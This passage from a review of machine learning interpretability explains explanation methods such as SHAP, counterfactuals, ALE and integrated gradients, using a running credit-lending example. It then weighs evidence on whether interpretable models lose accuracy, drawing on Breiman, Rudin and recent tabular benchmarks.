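In the second row, knowing that she is young is enough to infer that her account is new, so whichever fact comes first gets the whole 0.15. Filling in the unknown inputs from applicants in general shows which inputs the model uses, but it involves made-up people, such as a 50-year-old with a new account. Filling them in from matching applicants avoids this but gives credit to inputs the model never used. An auditor looking for inputs that stand in for age might want the version based on matching applicants, while a refused applicant should get the one based on applicants in general. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using matching applicants, then simplify the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent, which makes it the same as using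 applicants in general.

The exact formula is also expensive. Nineteen inputs, the number in the Federal Reserve staff's model, have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but with weights that make the answer converge on the Shapley values. With M inputs, a combination of k of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

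where C(M, k) is the number of combinations of that size. For four inputs, this gives 0.25 to combinations of one or three inputs and 0.125 to combinations of two. LIME's weights, in contrast, fall steadily with distance from the original case. There are also faster versions for particular types of model, which *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists as LinearSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP.

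For a linear model with independent inputs, the share of input i is its weight times its difference from its average, wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Lundberg and Lee give the model's constant term as the starting value in this case. That appears to be a slip, because the shares must be added to the average prediction to give the model's prediction.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with another outcome

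A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. An applicant who learns only that credit use contributed 0.3 to her score does not know how much she would have to reduce it to be accepted.

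To find a counterfactual x′ for an applicant x, they fix the model and search for a small change that produces the desired output y′:

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original. The search goes as follows:

1. Start from a random x′ and adjust it to reduce the total.
2. Increase λ and repeat until f(x′) is close enough to y′.
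3. Run the search again from other starting points and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that follows the slope of a neural network's output. The output of the lender's trees changes in steps, so it has no slope to follow. The lender would have to try changes and rerun the trees on each one.

Everything depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would give each student an average prediction. One white student had a previous grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. With race held at valid values, three definitions of distance gave these answers:

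| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by how much each input varies | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by how much each input varies | 3.7 | 32.4 |

No student can have a grade average of −1.6. The first distance treats a point of grade average and a point on the exam as equal, although exam scores vary far more. Wachter and colleagues recommend the last one, in which

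d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for input k and the median. This distance tends to change few inputs, so the result fits in a sentence. It also exposed a bias in the network. For both black students in the example, the nearest case with an average prediction was a white student with a higher exam score.

The distance does not resolve Rudin's objection that the lender cannot tell which change is easiest for the applicant. On the lender's card, the refused applicant can lose a point by cutting her credit use from 60% to 45% or by waiting until her two-year-old account is three years old. If the MAD is 20 percentage points for credit use and 3 years for account age, the first change has a distance of 15/20 = 0.75 and the second 1/3 = 0.33. The formula selects the one-year wait, although she might be able to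 pay down her balance this month. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals. Their method also changes inputs independently, so it may ignore that a new job with a higher salary would reset an applicant's time in employment.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

A developer or auditor who wants to know how the model treats credit use in general can plot it. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot. To draw one, the analyst sets every applicant's credit use to 0%, leaves the rest of their records alone, runs them all through the model and averages the results. She repeats this at 10%, 20% and so on, then joins the averages. For N applicants, the height of the curve at value v is

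PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, other inputs of applicant i)

The average shown in a partial dependence plot can hide opposite effects. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated this with generated data in which an input lowered the outcome by 5 per unit for about half of the cases and raised it by 5 for the rest. The partial dependence plot of a boosted model trained on this data was nearly flat, as if the input did not matter. The paper proposed drawing a separate line for every case, a method it called individual conditional expectation (ICE). The ICE plot of the same model showed two bundles of lines, one rising and one falling.

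Goldstein and colleagues also examined a random forest that predicted Boston house prices from neighbourhood features. On average, the age of the homes made little difference to the predictions. But when they started all the lines from the same point and coloured them by number of rooms, they saw that predicted prices rose with age where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. An analyst has to guess which second input to use for the colours. *VINE* (2019) reduces this guesswork by grouping lines with similar shapes.

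Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because the plot pairs values that never occur together. To plot the age of the oldest account, the analyst sets it to 20 years for every applicant, even those who are 19. The trees still return a prediction for these applicants, but it is close to arbitrary because no training case resembled them. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) showed that such combinations can make the whole curve unreliable.

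Averaging only over applicants whose accounts are about the right age would remedy this, but the curve would then mix the effect of account age with the effects of other differences between applicants. Applicants with old accounts also tend to be older and may differ in other ways, so the curve could slope even if the model ignored account age.

Apley instead averages small changes, in a method called accumulated local effects, or ALE:

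1. Divide the range of the input into intervals.
2. For each applicant in an interval, run the model with the input at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Suppose that moving an account from two years to three lowers estimated risk by an average of 4 percentage points among people in that interval, and that moving it from three years to four lowers risk by an average of 2 points among people in the next interval. The curve then falls by 6 points over the two intervals. ALE compares each applicant with themselves and changes their account age by no more than one interval, which keeps the invented applicants close to real ones. It also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence, but opposite effects still cancel out in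 its averages.

Researchers still use and extend ALE. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applies it with 20 intervals to show how a rule-based survival model responds to each input. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses it to rank inputs by importance, because existing rankings often differ drastically depending on whether they treat correlated inputs as independent.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

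An analyst can find out how a neural network's output responds to small changes in its inputs without testing each change. Training already involves calculating gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each weight, and the same calculation gives the rate for each input.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make saliency maps. They take the network's score S for a label such as "dog", calculate its gradient at the given picture, and set the brightness of each point on the map to

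M = the largest of |∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green| and |∂S/∂blue|

A saliency map is a dark copy of the picture with bright spots on the most influential pixels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects, with a network trained only on labels for whole pictures. This method missed the object in 46.4% of test pictures, with five guesses allowed per picture. The winner of that year's competition, which had trained on the objects' positions, missed 29.9%. The maps evidently contain information about where the object is, but this does not prove that they describe how the network recognised it.

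A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss the effect of larger changes, as LIME can with a very small σ. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would assign x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

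Their alternative, integrated gradients, requires a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black picture. The steps are:

1. Make a series of pictures that fade in evenly from the baseline to the real one. Between 20 and 300 are usually enough.
2. Calculate the gradient at each of them.
3. Average the gradients for each pixel and multiply by the change in that pixel.

As a formula, the share of input i is

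(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The function that flattens out has a gradient of 1 for half the distance from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the share of x is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′) if the steps are small enough. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this sum and use more steps if it doesn't match.

Integrated gradients give 0.4 and 0.3 for the score with the new account and the heavy credit use, the same as Shapley values. The two methods can also disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients assign the whole change to the input that reached 1, because it is the smaller one throughout. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

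The choice of baseline affects the result most. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any black pixel, so a zebra's black stripes would get no credit for the label "zebra". With a baseline of random noise, they would get some. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and gives four other sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely.

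The method has helped developers find faults. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical shares despite being bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not pass on enough information about neighbouring atoms. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the method revealed that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

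### Rule lists, sparse trees and prototypes

A transparent model needs no baseline, neighbourhood or invented applicants. The difficulty lies in finding a model that is both small and accurate.

A falling rule list is a rule list that runs from the highest risk to the lowest, so staff can stop reading once the risk is acceptable. An invented list for the lender might be:

| Rule | Estimated risk |
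|---|---|
| If an account is 90 days or more overdue | 45% |
| Otherwise, if the oldest account is under three years old and credit use is over 50% | 27% |
| Otherwise, if there were three or more recent applications | 12% |
| Otherwise | 4% |

Older algorithms build rule lists and trees greedily, choosing the test that helps most at each step and never revising earlier choices. This can miss a pair of tests that are useful only together. Newer algorithms search for the tree that minimizes Rudin's measure, which is the error rate plus λ times the number of leaves. There are too many trees to try individually, so these algorithms rule out whole groups at once. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.15 and λ is 0.01. If a half-built tree has four finished leaves that already misclassify 12% of all cases, every completion will score at least 0.12 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.16. That is worse than 0.15, so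 the algorithm can discard all the completions without examining them.

Angelino and colleagues published such an algorithm for rule lists in 2017, and Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) does the same for trees. GOSDT works on yes-or-no inputs, so someone first has to divide a number such as credit use into ranges, and the search cannot find a cut-off that this step left out. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods, including GOSDT, and found that those which optimise for small models take significantly longer to train.

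Prototype networks, such as the bird classifier by Rudin and her colleagues, classify pictures by comparing them with stored examples called prototypes. The network turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers and measures its distance from every prototype. It converts the smallest distance for each prototype into a similarity, multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training picture, so that the user can look at it. The user then sees the new bird's head beside a stored head, with the points that the match added to the score. The number of prototypes determines the length of the explanation. The distance measure can mislead users, because two patches with similar numbers may not look alike to a person, or may match in colour when the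 user assumes they match in shape.

### Generalized additive models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

Generalized additive models, or GAMs, which add up one curve per input, date from the 1980s. The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, fits the curves with boosted trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released it as part of a free software package of the same name. Its formula is

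g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a starting level, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, each fᵢⱼ is a joint term for a pair of inputs, and g converts the outcome to a suitable scale. For a probability, g is usually the logarithm of the odds. The training works like this:

1. Start with flat curves.
2. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors, using only the first input, and add a small fraction of it to that input's curve.
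3. Do the same for the next input, and so on through all of them.
4. Repeat the cycle thousands of times.
5. Find the pairs of inputs whose combined effect the curves miss, and fit a term for each.
6. Repeat the procedure on random samples of the data and average the results.

Because each step is so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters, and training divides an effect among correlated inputs instead of assigning it all to the first one. The finished model may contain many thousands of trees, but each tree in the main part uses only one input, so the software can combine them into one table per input. To make a prediction, it looks up one number per term and adds them.

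For the refused applicant, an invented EBM might produce these numbers:

| Term | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | | −3.0 |
| Credit use | 60% | +1.2 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | +0.8 |
| Late payments | None | −0.3 |
| Credit use with age of oldest account | 60% and 2 years | +0.3 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

A total of −1.0 means a risk of 1 / (1 + e¹) = 27%. If the curve's contribution is +0.3 at 45% credit use, and the joint term drops to zero, the total becomes −2.2 and her risk 10%. The lender can work this out without rerunning the model. The joint term is also listed separately, whereas Shapley values would divide it between credit use and account age.

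The number of joint terms affects the result most. Each can improve the predictions, but a reader has to combine it with two curves to understand either input. Charran (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warns that EBMs can include spurious joint terms with redundant inputs and that a single input can dominate all the joint terms. When inputs are correlated, several sets of curves can also fit the data, which is the nonidentifiability that Zhang and colleagues warn about in GAMs.

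Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are in active use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes them, and *Analyzing Country-Level Vaccination Rates and Determinants of Practical Capacity* (2025) uses one to study why countries differed in their ability to give COVID-19 vaccines. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) proposes further improvements to EBMs.

### The methods compared

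Trepan's influence continues mainly through later methods that also train a decision tree on a black-box model's predictions. The other methods described here were still in use in 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Problem solved | Access needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan (1996) | Imitating the whole model | Queries and training data | A small tree omits detail, and some invented cases are impossible |
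| LIME (2016) | One prediction | Queries | Depends on the size of the neighbourhood and on random variants |
| SHAP (2017) | One prediction | Queries and background data | Depends on how the analyst fills in missing inputs, and hides joint effects |
| Counterfactuals (2017) | One prediction | Queries; gradients speed up the search | The nearest change may be impractical |
| Partial dependence (2001), ICE (2013) | Inspection | Queries and data | Correlated inputs produce impossible cases |
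| ALE (2016) | Inspection | Queries and data | Averages away opposite effects |
| Saliency maps (2013) | One prediction | The network's gradients | Misses inputs whose effect has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients (2017) | One prediction | The network's gradients | Depends on the baseline |
| Optimal rule lists (2017) and sparse trees (2020) | Transparent design | Training data with outcomes | Slow to train, and numbers need dividing into ranges |
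| Prototype networks (2018) | Transparent design | Training data with outcomes | The network's idea of similarity may not match a person's |
| EBM (2019) | Transparent design | Training data with outcomes | Spurious joint terms, and ambiguous curves for correlated inputs |

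## Why models grew more complex, and whether interpretability costs accuracy

If the lender's five-line card predicted defaults as well as its thousand trees, the lender would have little need for methods that explain the trees. Many people in machine learning assume that the card must predict worse. The best-known statement of that view dates from 2001, when most statisticians still used simple formulas and rarely checked how well those formulas predicted.

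### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman spent thirteen years as a consultant before he joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. One of his projects was to forecast ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, using linear regressions on more than 450 weather measurements. The project failed because the model gave too many false alarms.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. In the data modelling culture, statisticians assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise, and draw conclusions from the estimated weights. In the algorithmic culture, they treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture.

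Breiman thought that statisticians who assumed a formula for their data tested it badly. They relied on goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether the data look compatible with the formula. When he generated data with a known amount of curvature, the standard tests accepted a straight-line formula until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to count a model's mistakes on new cases, a test that a model can pass even if no one can read its form.

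Breiman then graded two kinds of model. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a tree about court delays to a group of Colorado judges, and one of them recognised a slow district from it at once. Random forests, his preferred method, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. These are some of the error rates behind the grades:

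| Data | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. People who use post hoc explanations still follow that order.

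The table supports a weaker conclusion than Breiman's. The forest removed almost three quarters of the errors on letters but only about 4% of them on diabetes, so the accuracy lost by using a single tree depends heavily on the problem. The single trees also came from CART, an algorithm Breiman had helped to design, which chooses its tests greedily and so may miss a better tree. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman treated CART's failures as failures of decision trees in general.

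### Competitions, raw data and scale

Competitions encouraged people to work on accuracy alone. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could cut the error of its film-rating predictions by 10%. The winners in 2009 blended the outputs of hundreds of models. Netflix never put the full blend into service, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. Academic publishing encouraged a similar focus on accuracy. Rudin recalls that papers were full of tables showing tiny improvements, and that readers suspected researchers of preparing the data differently for some methods or rerunning experiments until they got the result they wanted.

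Deep neural networks brought a different kind of complexity because they learn their own intermediate features from raw measurements or pixels, and these features have no names. Breiman designed features by hand when he wanted to detect chlorine in chemicals from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. He researched what chlorine looks like in such data and used what he learned to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A decision tree that used these questions was right 95% of the time, and a person could at least read them.

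Neural networks greatly reduced errors in image recognition. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won the field's main contest with an error rate of 15.3% when allowed five guesses per picture. The runner-up, which used features that people had designed, had an error rate of 26.2%.

Researchers then found that networks kept improving as they grew larger and were trained on more data. Before 2001, a credit-scoring researcher built a network with 2,000 weights. AlexNet had about 60 million, the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. The companies with the strongest closed models generally no longer publish the number of weights.

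### Profit and labour

Rudin's 2018 paper against explaining black boxes points to profit as a reason a company would use a complicated model even for a small table of criminal or credit records. A company can charge for every use of a secret formula, but it would struggle to sell three short rules. The company also may not be harmed by a wrong prediction. During the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary air-quality model that Google was using rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars.

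Simple models also take work. Finding the best small tree is computationally hard, and a subject expert has to decide which constraints make sense. Computing has become much cheaper since Breiman designed CART in 1984, but the expert's time has not. According to Rudin, current algorithms find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

Using an interpretable model can improve accuracy. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, they noticed faults in the data and helped fix them, and the predictions improved.

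Rudin adds a cultural reason for the neglect of such models. Breiman's data modellers wanted simple formulas but did not test their predictions, while the algorithmic modellers tested predictions without caring about simplicity. Hardly anyone tried to build models that were both readable and accurate, so people who compared the two groups' models saw a trade-off.

### Simple models that kept up

Evidence against the trade-off existed before Breiman described it. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single input. On most of 16 datasets, their accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of full decision trees. This result reflects the datasets as much as the rules, since researchers were comparing sophisticated methods on easy problems.

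Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that a simple model usually achieves most of the possible improvement over guessing. Later refinements add little, and other uncertainties can easily outweigh them. For example, a lender trains a model on people who borrowed two years ago and uses it on today's applicants. The lender also has to decide whether "bad" means 60 days overdue or 90. If the change in applicants or the choice of definition matters more than the difference between a scorecard and a tree-based model, a small advantage on held-out data may disappear in use.

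Bruce Hoadley, a credit scorer at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), wrote one of the published comments on Breiman's article. Rudin recounts that he built additive scorecards with 27 to 36 inputs and found that they all did equally well on the test sample. Adjusting them for particular groups of borrowers didn't improve them. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's network with 2,000 weights, built on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's algorithm was an exception.

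Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending and that can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin compared it with a rule list that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives, and each was right about two-thirds of the time. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because nobody outside the company knows how complex COMPAS is, and Rudin suspects that it is fairly simple.

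A 2018 contest tested the assumption more directly. FICO, Google and several universities released about 10,000 anonymised records of people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. They asked teams to build a black box that predicted repayment and then explain it. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted a transparent model instead. The model sorted the inputs into small groups, calculated a readable score for each and combined the scores. The team reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. On these records, additive models, boosted trees and networks all tend to classify 70% to 75% of people correctly. Rudin cites later work on FICO data that also found no trade-off.

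These examples come mostly from people arguing for simple models, and crime and credit are both hard to predict. They show that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, and Rudin has proposed a theory of when this happens.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many different models often have nearly the same error. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 out of 30 possible inputs for a linear regression. Breiman observed that many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error, and each makes a different set of inputs look important. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally good.

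The Rashomon set collects all these good models. If F is a class of models, L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model in the class, then

R(ε) = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the analyst is willing to ignore. Breiman used the effect against data modellers, who could not know which of their well-fitting formulas was true. Rudin, working with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, uses it to argue that a simple model is probably in the set.

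Suppose, for example, that a card has only one weight. A computer can use any value, such as 1.37, but a readable card needs a whole number. If all weights between 1.3 and 2.6 predict about equally well, the card can use 2. A range this wide must contain a whole number because it spans more than 1. If only weights between 1.3 and 1.6 predict well, there is no whole number among them, and the readable card is somewhat less accurate.

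The general version replaces the number line with a space of functions. It has two conditions:

1. Simple models are spread throughout the space, so that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ.
2. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning all the models within δ of some central model.

The simple model nearest to the centre then lies inside the ball, so it is in the Rashomon set. If several such balls fit into the set without overlapping, the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

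Noise makes the second condition more likely to hold. Two applicants with identical records may behave differently because one later loses her job, and no model can tell them apart. Rudin argues that such noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, which leads the analyst to use a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well. By contrast, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a model can get close to zero errors, and far fewer models may do equally well. Rudin thinks this is why huge networks dominate vision and language but had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems.

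The theory shows that a simpler model exists under certain conditions, but that model might be a curve of lower degree rather than a five-line card. Rudin says that linear models were about the best possible for the New York manholes, but that many other noisy problems need somewhat more, such as an additive model or an optimised tree. A lender also cannot easily measure its Rashomon set, so it is simpler to train a small model and see how well it performs.

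When several credit scorecards are equally accurate, an applicant's reasons for refusal, and possibly the refusal itself, depend on which one the lender happens to pick. One might penalise heavy credit use and another might penalise recent applications. The reasons taken from each card would accurately explain that card's decision.

### Comparisons on many tables

Benchmarks that cover many datasets reduce the risk that someone has picked a convenient example. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. More interpretable models could still be less accurate on average, because this conclusion rules out only the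 claim that they must always predict worse.

Twenty datasets are also too few for a reliable ranking. *OmniTabBench* (2026) drew random subsets from a much larger collection and ranked the same models on each. With fewer than about 50 datasets, the rankings changed drastically from one subset to the next, and some boosted trees or networks occasionally came first even though another model was best on average.

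The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the GAM built from boosted trees, does well in several comparisons. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports mean AUCs on 24 real datasets of 0.9094 for LightGBM, 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost, another boosting program. At these AUCs, a lender given 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good payer would rank only 14 more pairs correctly with LightGBM than with the EBM. Two models designed to stay small fell further behind, trailing the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point AUC scale across all 40 datasets, including 16 synthetic ones.

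A larger gap appears in TabArena, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They threw out duplicates, data from deterministic formulas, and tables that had started as images or other kinds of data. They rate models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. These were some of the ratings in June 2025, with each method tuned and several tuned versions combined:

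| Model | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 1201 | 14.9% |

With a lead of 240 Elo points, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the last column is more useful to a lender. Suppose the EBM has an AUC of 0.80, or an error of 0.20. If the gaps on the lender's data matched these averages, LightGBM would score about 0.81 and the best model about 0.83. A large lender might well care about that difference, though a small one might not notice it.

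The EBM still beat random forests, which Breiman had given an A+ for prediction. Combining several versions of the EBM is less useful if somebody has to read the result. With tuning alone, the EBM scored 1236 and LightGBM 1450. TabArena's maintainers disclose that some of them developed competing networks, but they took the EBM's tuning settings from its developers and let some of its runs exceed the time limit.

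Since then, tabular foundation models have become much more accurate than boosted trees. A developer trains one large network on many tables, often artificial ones. The lender then gives the network its records of past borrowers and a new applicant's details, and the network returns an estimate without further training. Each estimate therefore depends on both the network's weights and the whole table of past borrowers, which makes it even harder to follow than one from a thousand trees.

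*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported in September that one version of TabPFN-3.5 came first in all five of the paper's TabArena rankings. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model called Kumo-Tabular has 1957 points and LightGBM has 1410, which implies that Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. (Ratings shift as stronger models join, so these numbers do not match those from 2025.) This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's view that complex networks cannot do much for noisy problems. But the 51 datasets vary in noise, and an average over all of them does not show whether the gains came on problems like predicting default.

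How much accuracy a linear model loses also depends on the type of task. Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets that includes predictions for later periods and for groups absent from the training data. Linear models rank near the bottom overall, but their ratings imply that a tuned linear model should beat tuned LightGBM on about 25% of the 98 classification datasets, compared with only 9% of the 44 regression datasets, where the target is a number such as a price. On classification, the linear model also performs almost as well as a tuned random forest. Default prediction is a classification task, so the lender's card may lose less accuracy than the overall ranking suggests.

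Billa and colleagues found a similar contrast among interpretable methods. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets and an overlapping set of seven on 79 classification datasets with two possible outcomes. In regression, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, clearly outperformed linear models. In classification, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for a stable ranking. Measurable features of a dataset, such as its size or the balance between outcomes, did not help predict which method would perform best.

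The study included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models. It does show that the choice among transparent models can greatly affect accuracy, and that beating plain linear regression is weak evidence that a black box would beat an EBM. The study also compared optimal sparse trees with ordinary greedy ones. The optimal trees were much smaller and predicted almost as well. This supports Rudin's claim that small trees can be good, but not the hope that a better search would make them much more accurate.

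A black box can also help improve a transparent model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used a foundation model to choose four joint terms for an EBM. The resulting EBM ranked above XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets. A lender could use the same approach to find a combination of features worth adding to its card and still make every decision with it.

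### Images and language

Small transparent models, such as scorecards, do not compete with large networks on tasks like image recognition and translation. For these tasks, the choice is between an ordinary network and one constrained so that part of it is easier to follow.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, say that researchers have built many constrained vision networks that gain a lot of interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. They reject the common hypothetical choice between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one, because somebody could build an interpretable robot. These networks, such as the bird classifier that compares image patches with stored prototypes, make their last steps readable. The many layers that turn a patch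 into numbers remain as opaque as before, so these results do not show that a fully transparent model has matched the accuracy of an opaque one.

Barbiero and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". In their theory, a model can satisfy the premises for their idealised user and still represent any function that an unrestricted model could. Where the interpretable part cannot express everything, they add a residual model. They either shield the interpretable part from the residual model or require the residual model to keep the same interpretable properties.

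They built language models to this design and report that these performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. This shows that the constraints need not weaken a model of a given kind. It does not show that an interpretable model can match the strongest language models, because the design would also have to work at their scale.

### What the benchmarks do not measure

All these comparisons measure accuracy but rely on someone's judgement that one type of model is more interpretable than another. Billa and colleagues say they could not compare interpretability across types because it depends on human judgement and has no agreed standard. Within a type, they counted non-zero weights or tree nodes. An EBM with dozens of curves and joint terms therefore counts as interpretable just as a five-line card does, although the card is the only one an applicant could use without help.

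Some researchers have tried to measure interpretability by combining a model's number of parameters with people's rankings of model types. They found a significant negative correlation between interpretability and performance. This result depends on which models they included and how they weighted size. It also describes an average across model types, whereas a lender needs to know how well the best interpretable model performs.

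*Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg, describes a study in which researchers found three groups of algorithms rather than a smooth scale. The groups differ in how explainable they are and, to some extent, in performance. The researchers also found that a model's mathematical form does not guarantee that end users will find it explainable.

Most benchmarks also keep the data fixed. Erickson and colleagues note that they did no feature engineering, such as combining two columns into a more useful one, and that doing so could change the ranking. Rudin, Chen and colleagues make a related point about data cleaning. In practice, people examine a model's results and then correct the data or the measure of success, as the New York engineers did with their logistic regression. A benchmark would have shown a tie between logistic regression and boosting,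 but not the improvement that came from reading the logistic regression.

The lender can run a better test on its own records. It would first train the card, an EBM and the thousand trees on the same borrowers. Its credit staff would then examine the two readable models and correct any faults they find in the data. Finally, the lender would retrain all three models and compare them on people who borrowed later.

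## Proofs and computer tests of explanation methods

If the lender's comparison favours the thousand trees, the lender will have to explain a model nobody can read, and it will need reasons to believe the explanations. Two kinds of evidence require no human subjects. Researchers have proved theorems about what explanation methods can do, which hold wherever their assumptions hold. They have also run the methods in situations where the output should change, to see whether it does. These tests can give a reason to reject a method for a particular purpose, but they cannot prove a method right.

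### How hard explanations are to compute

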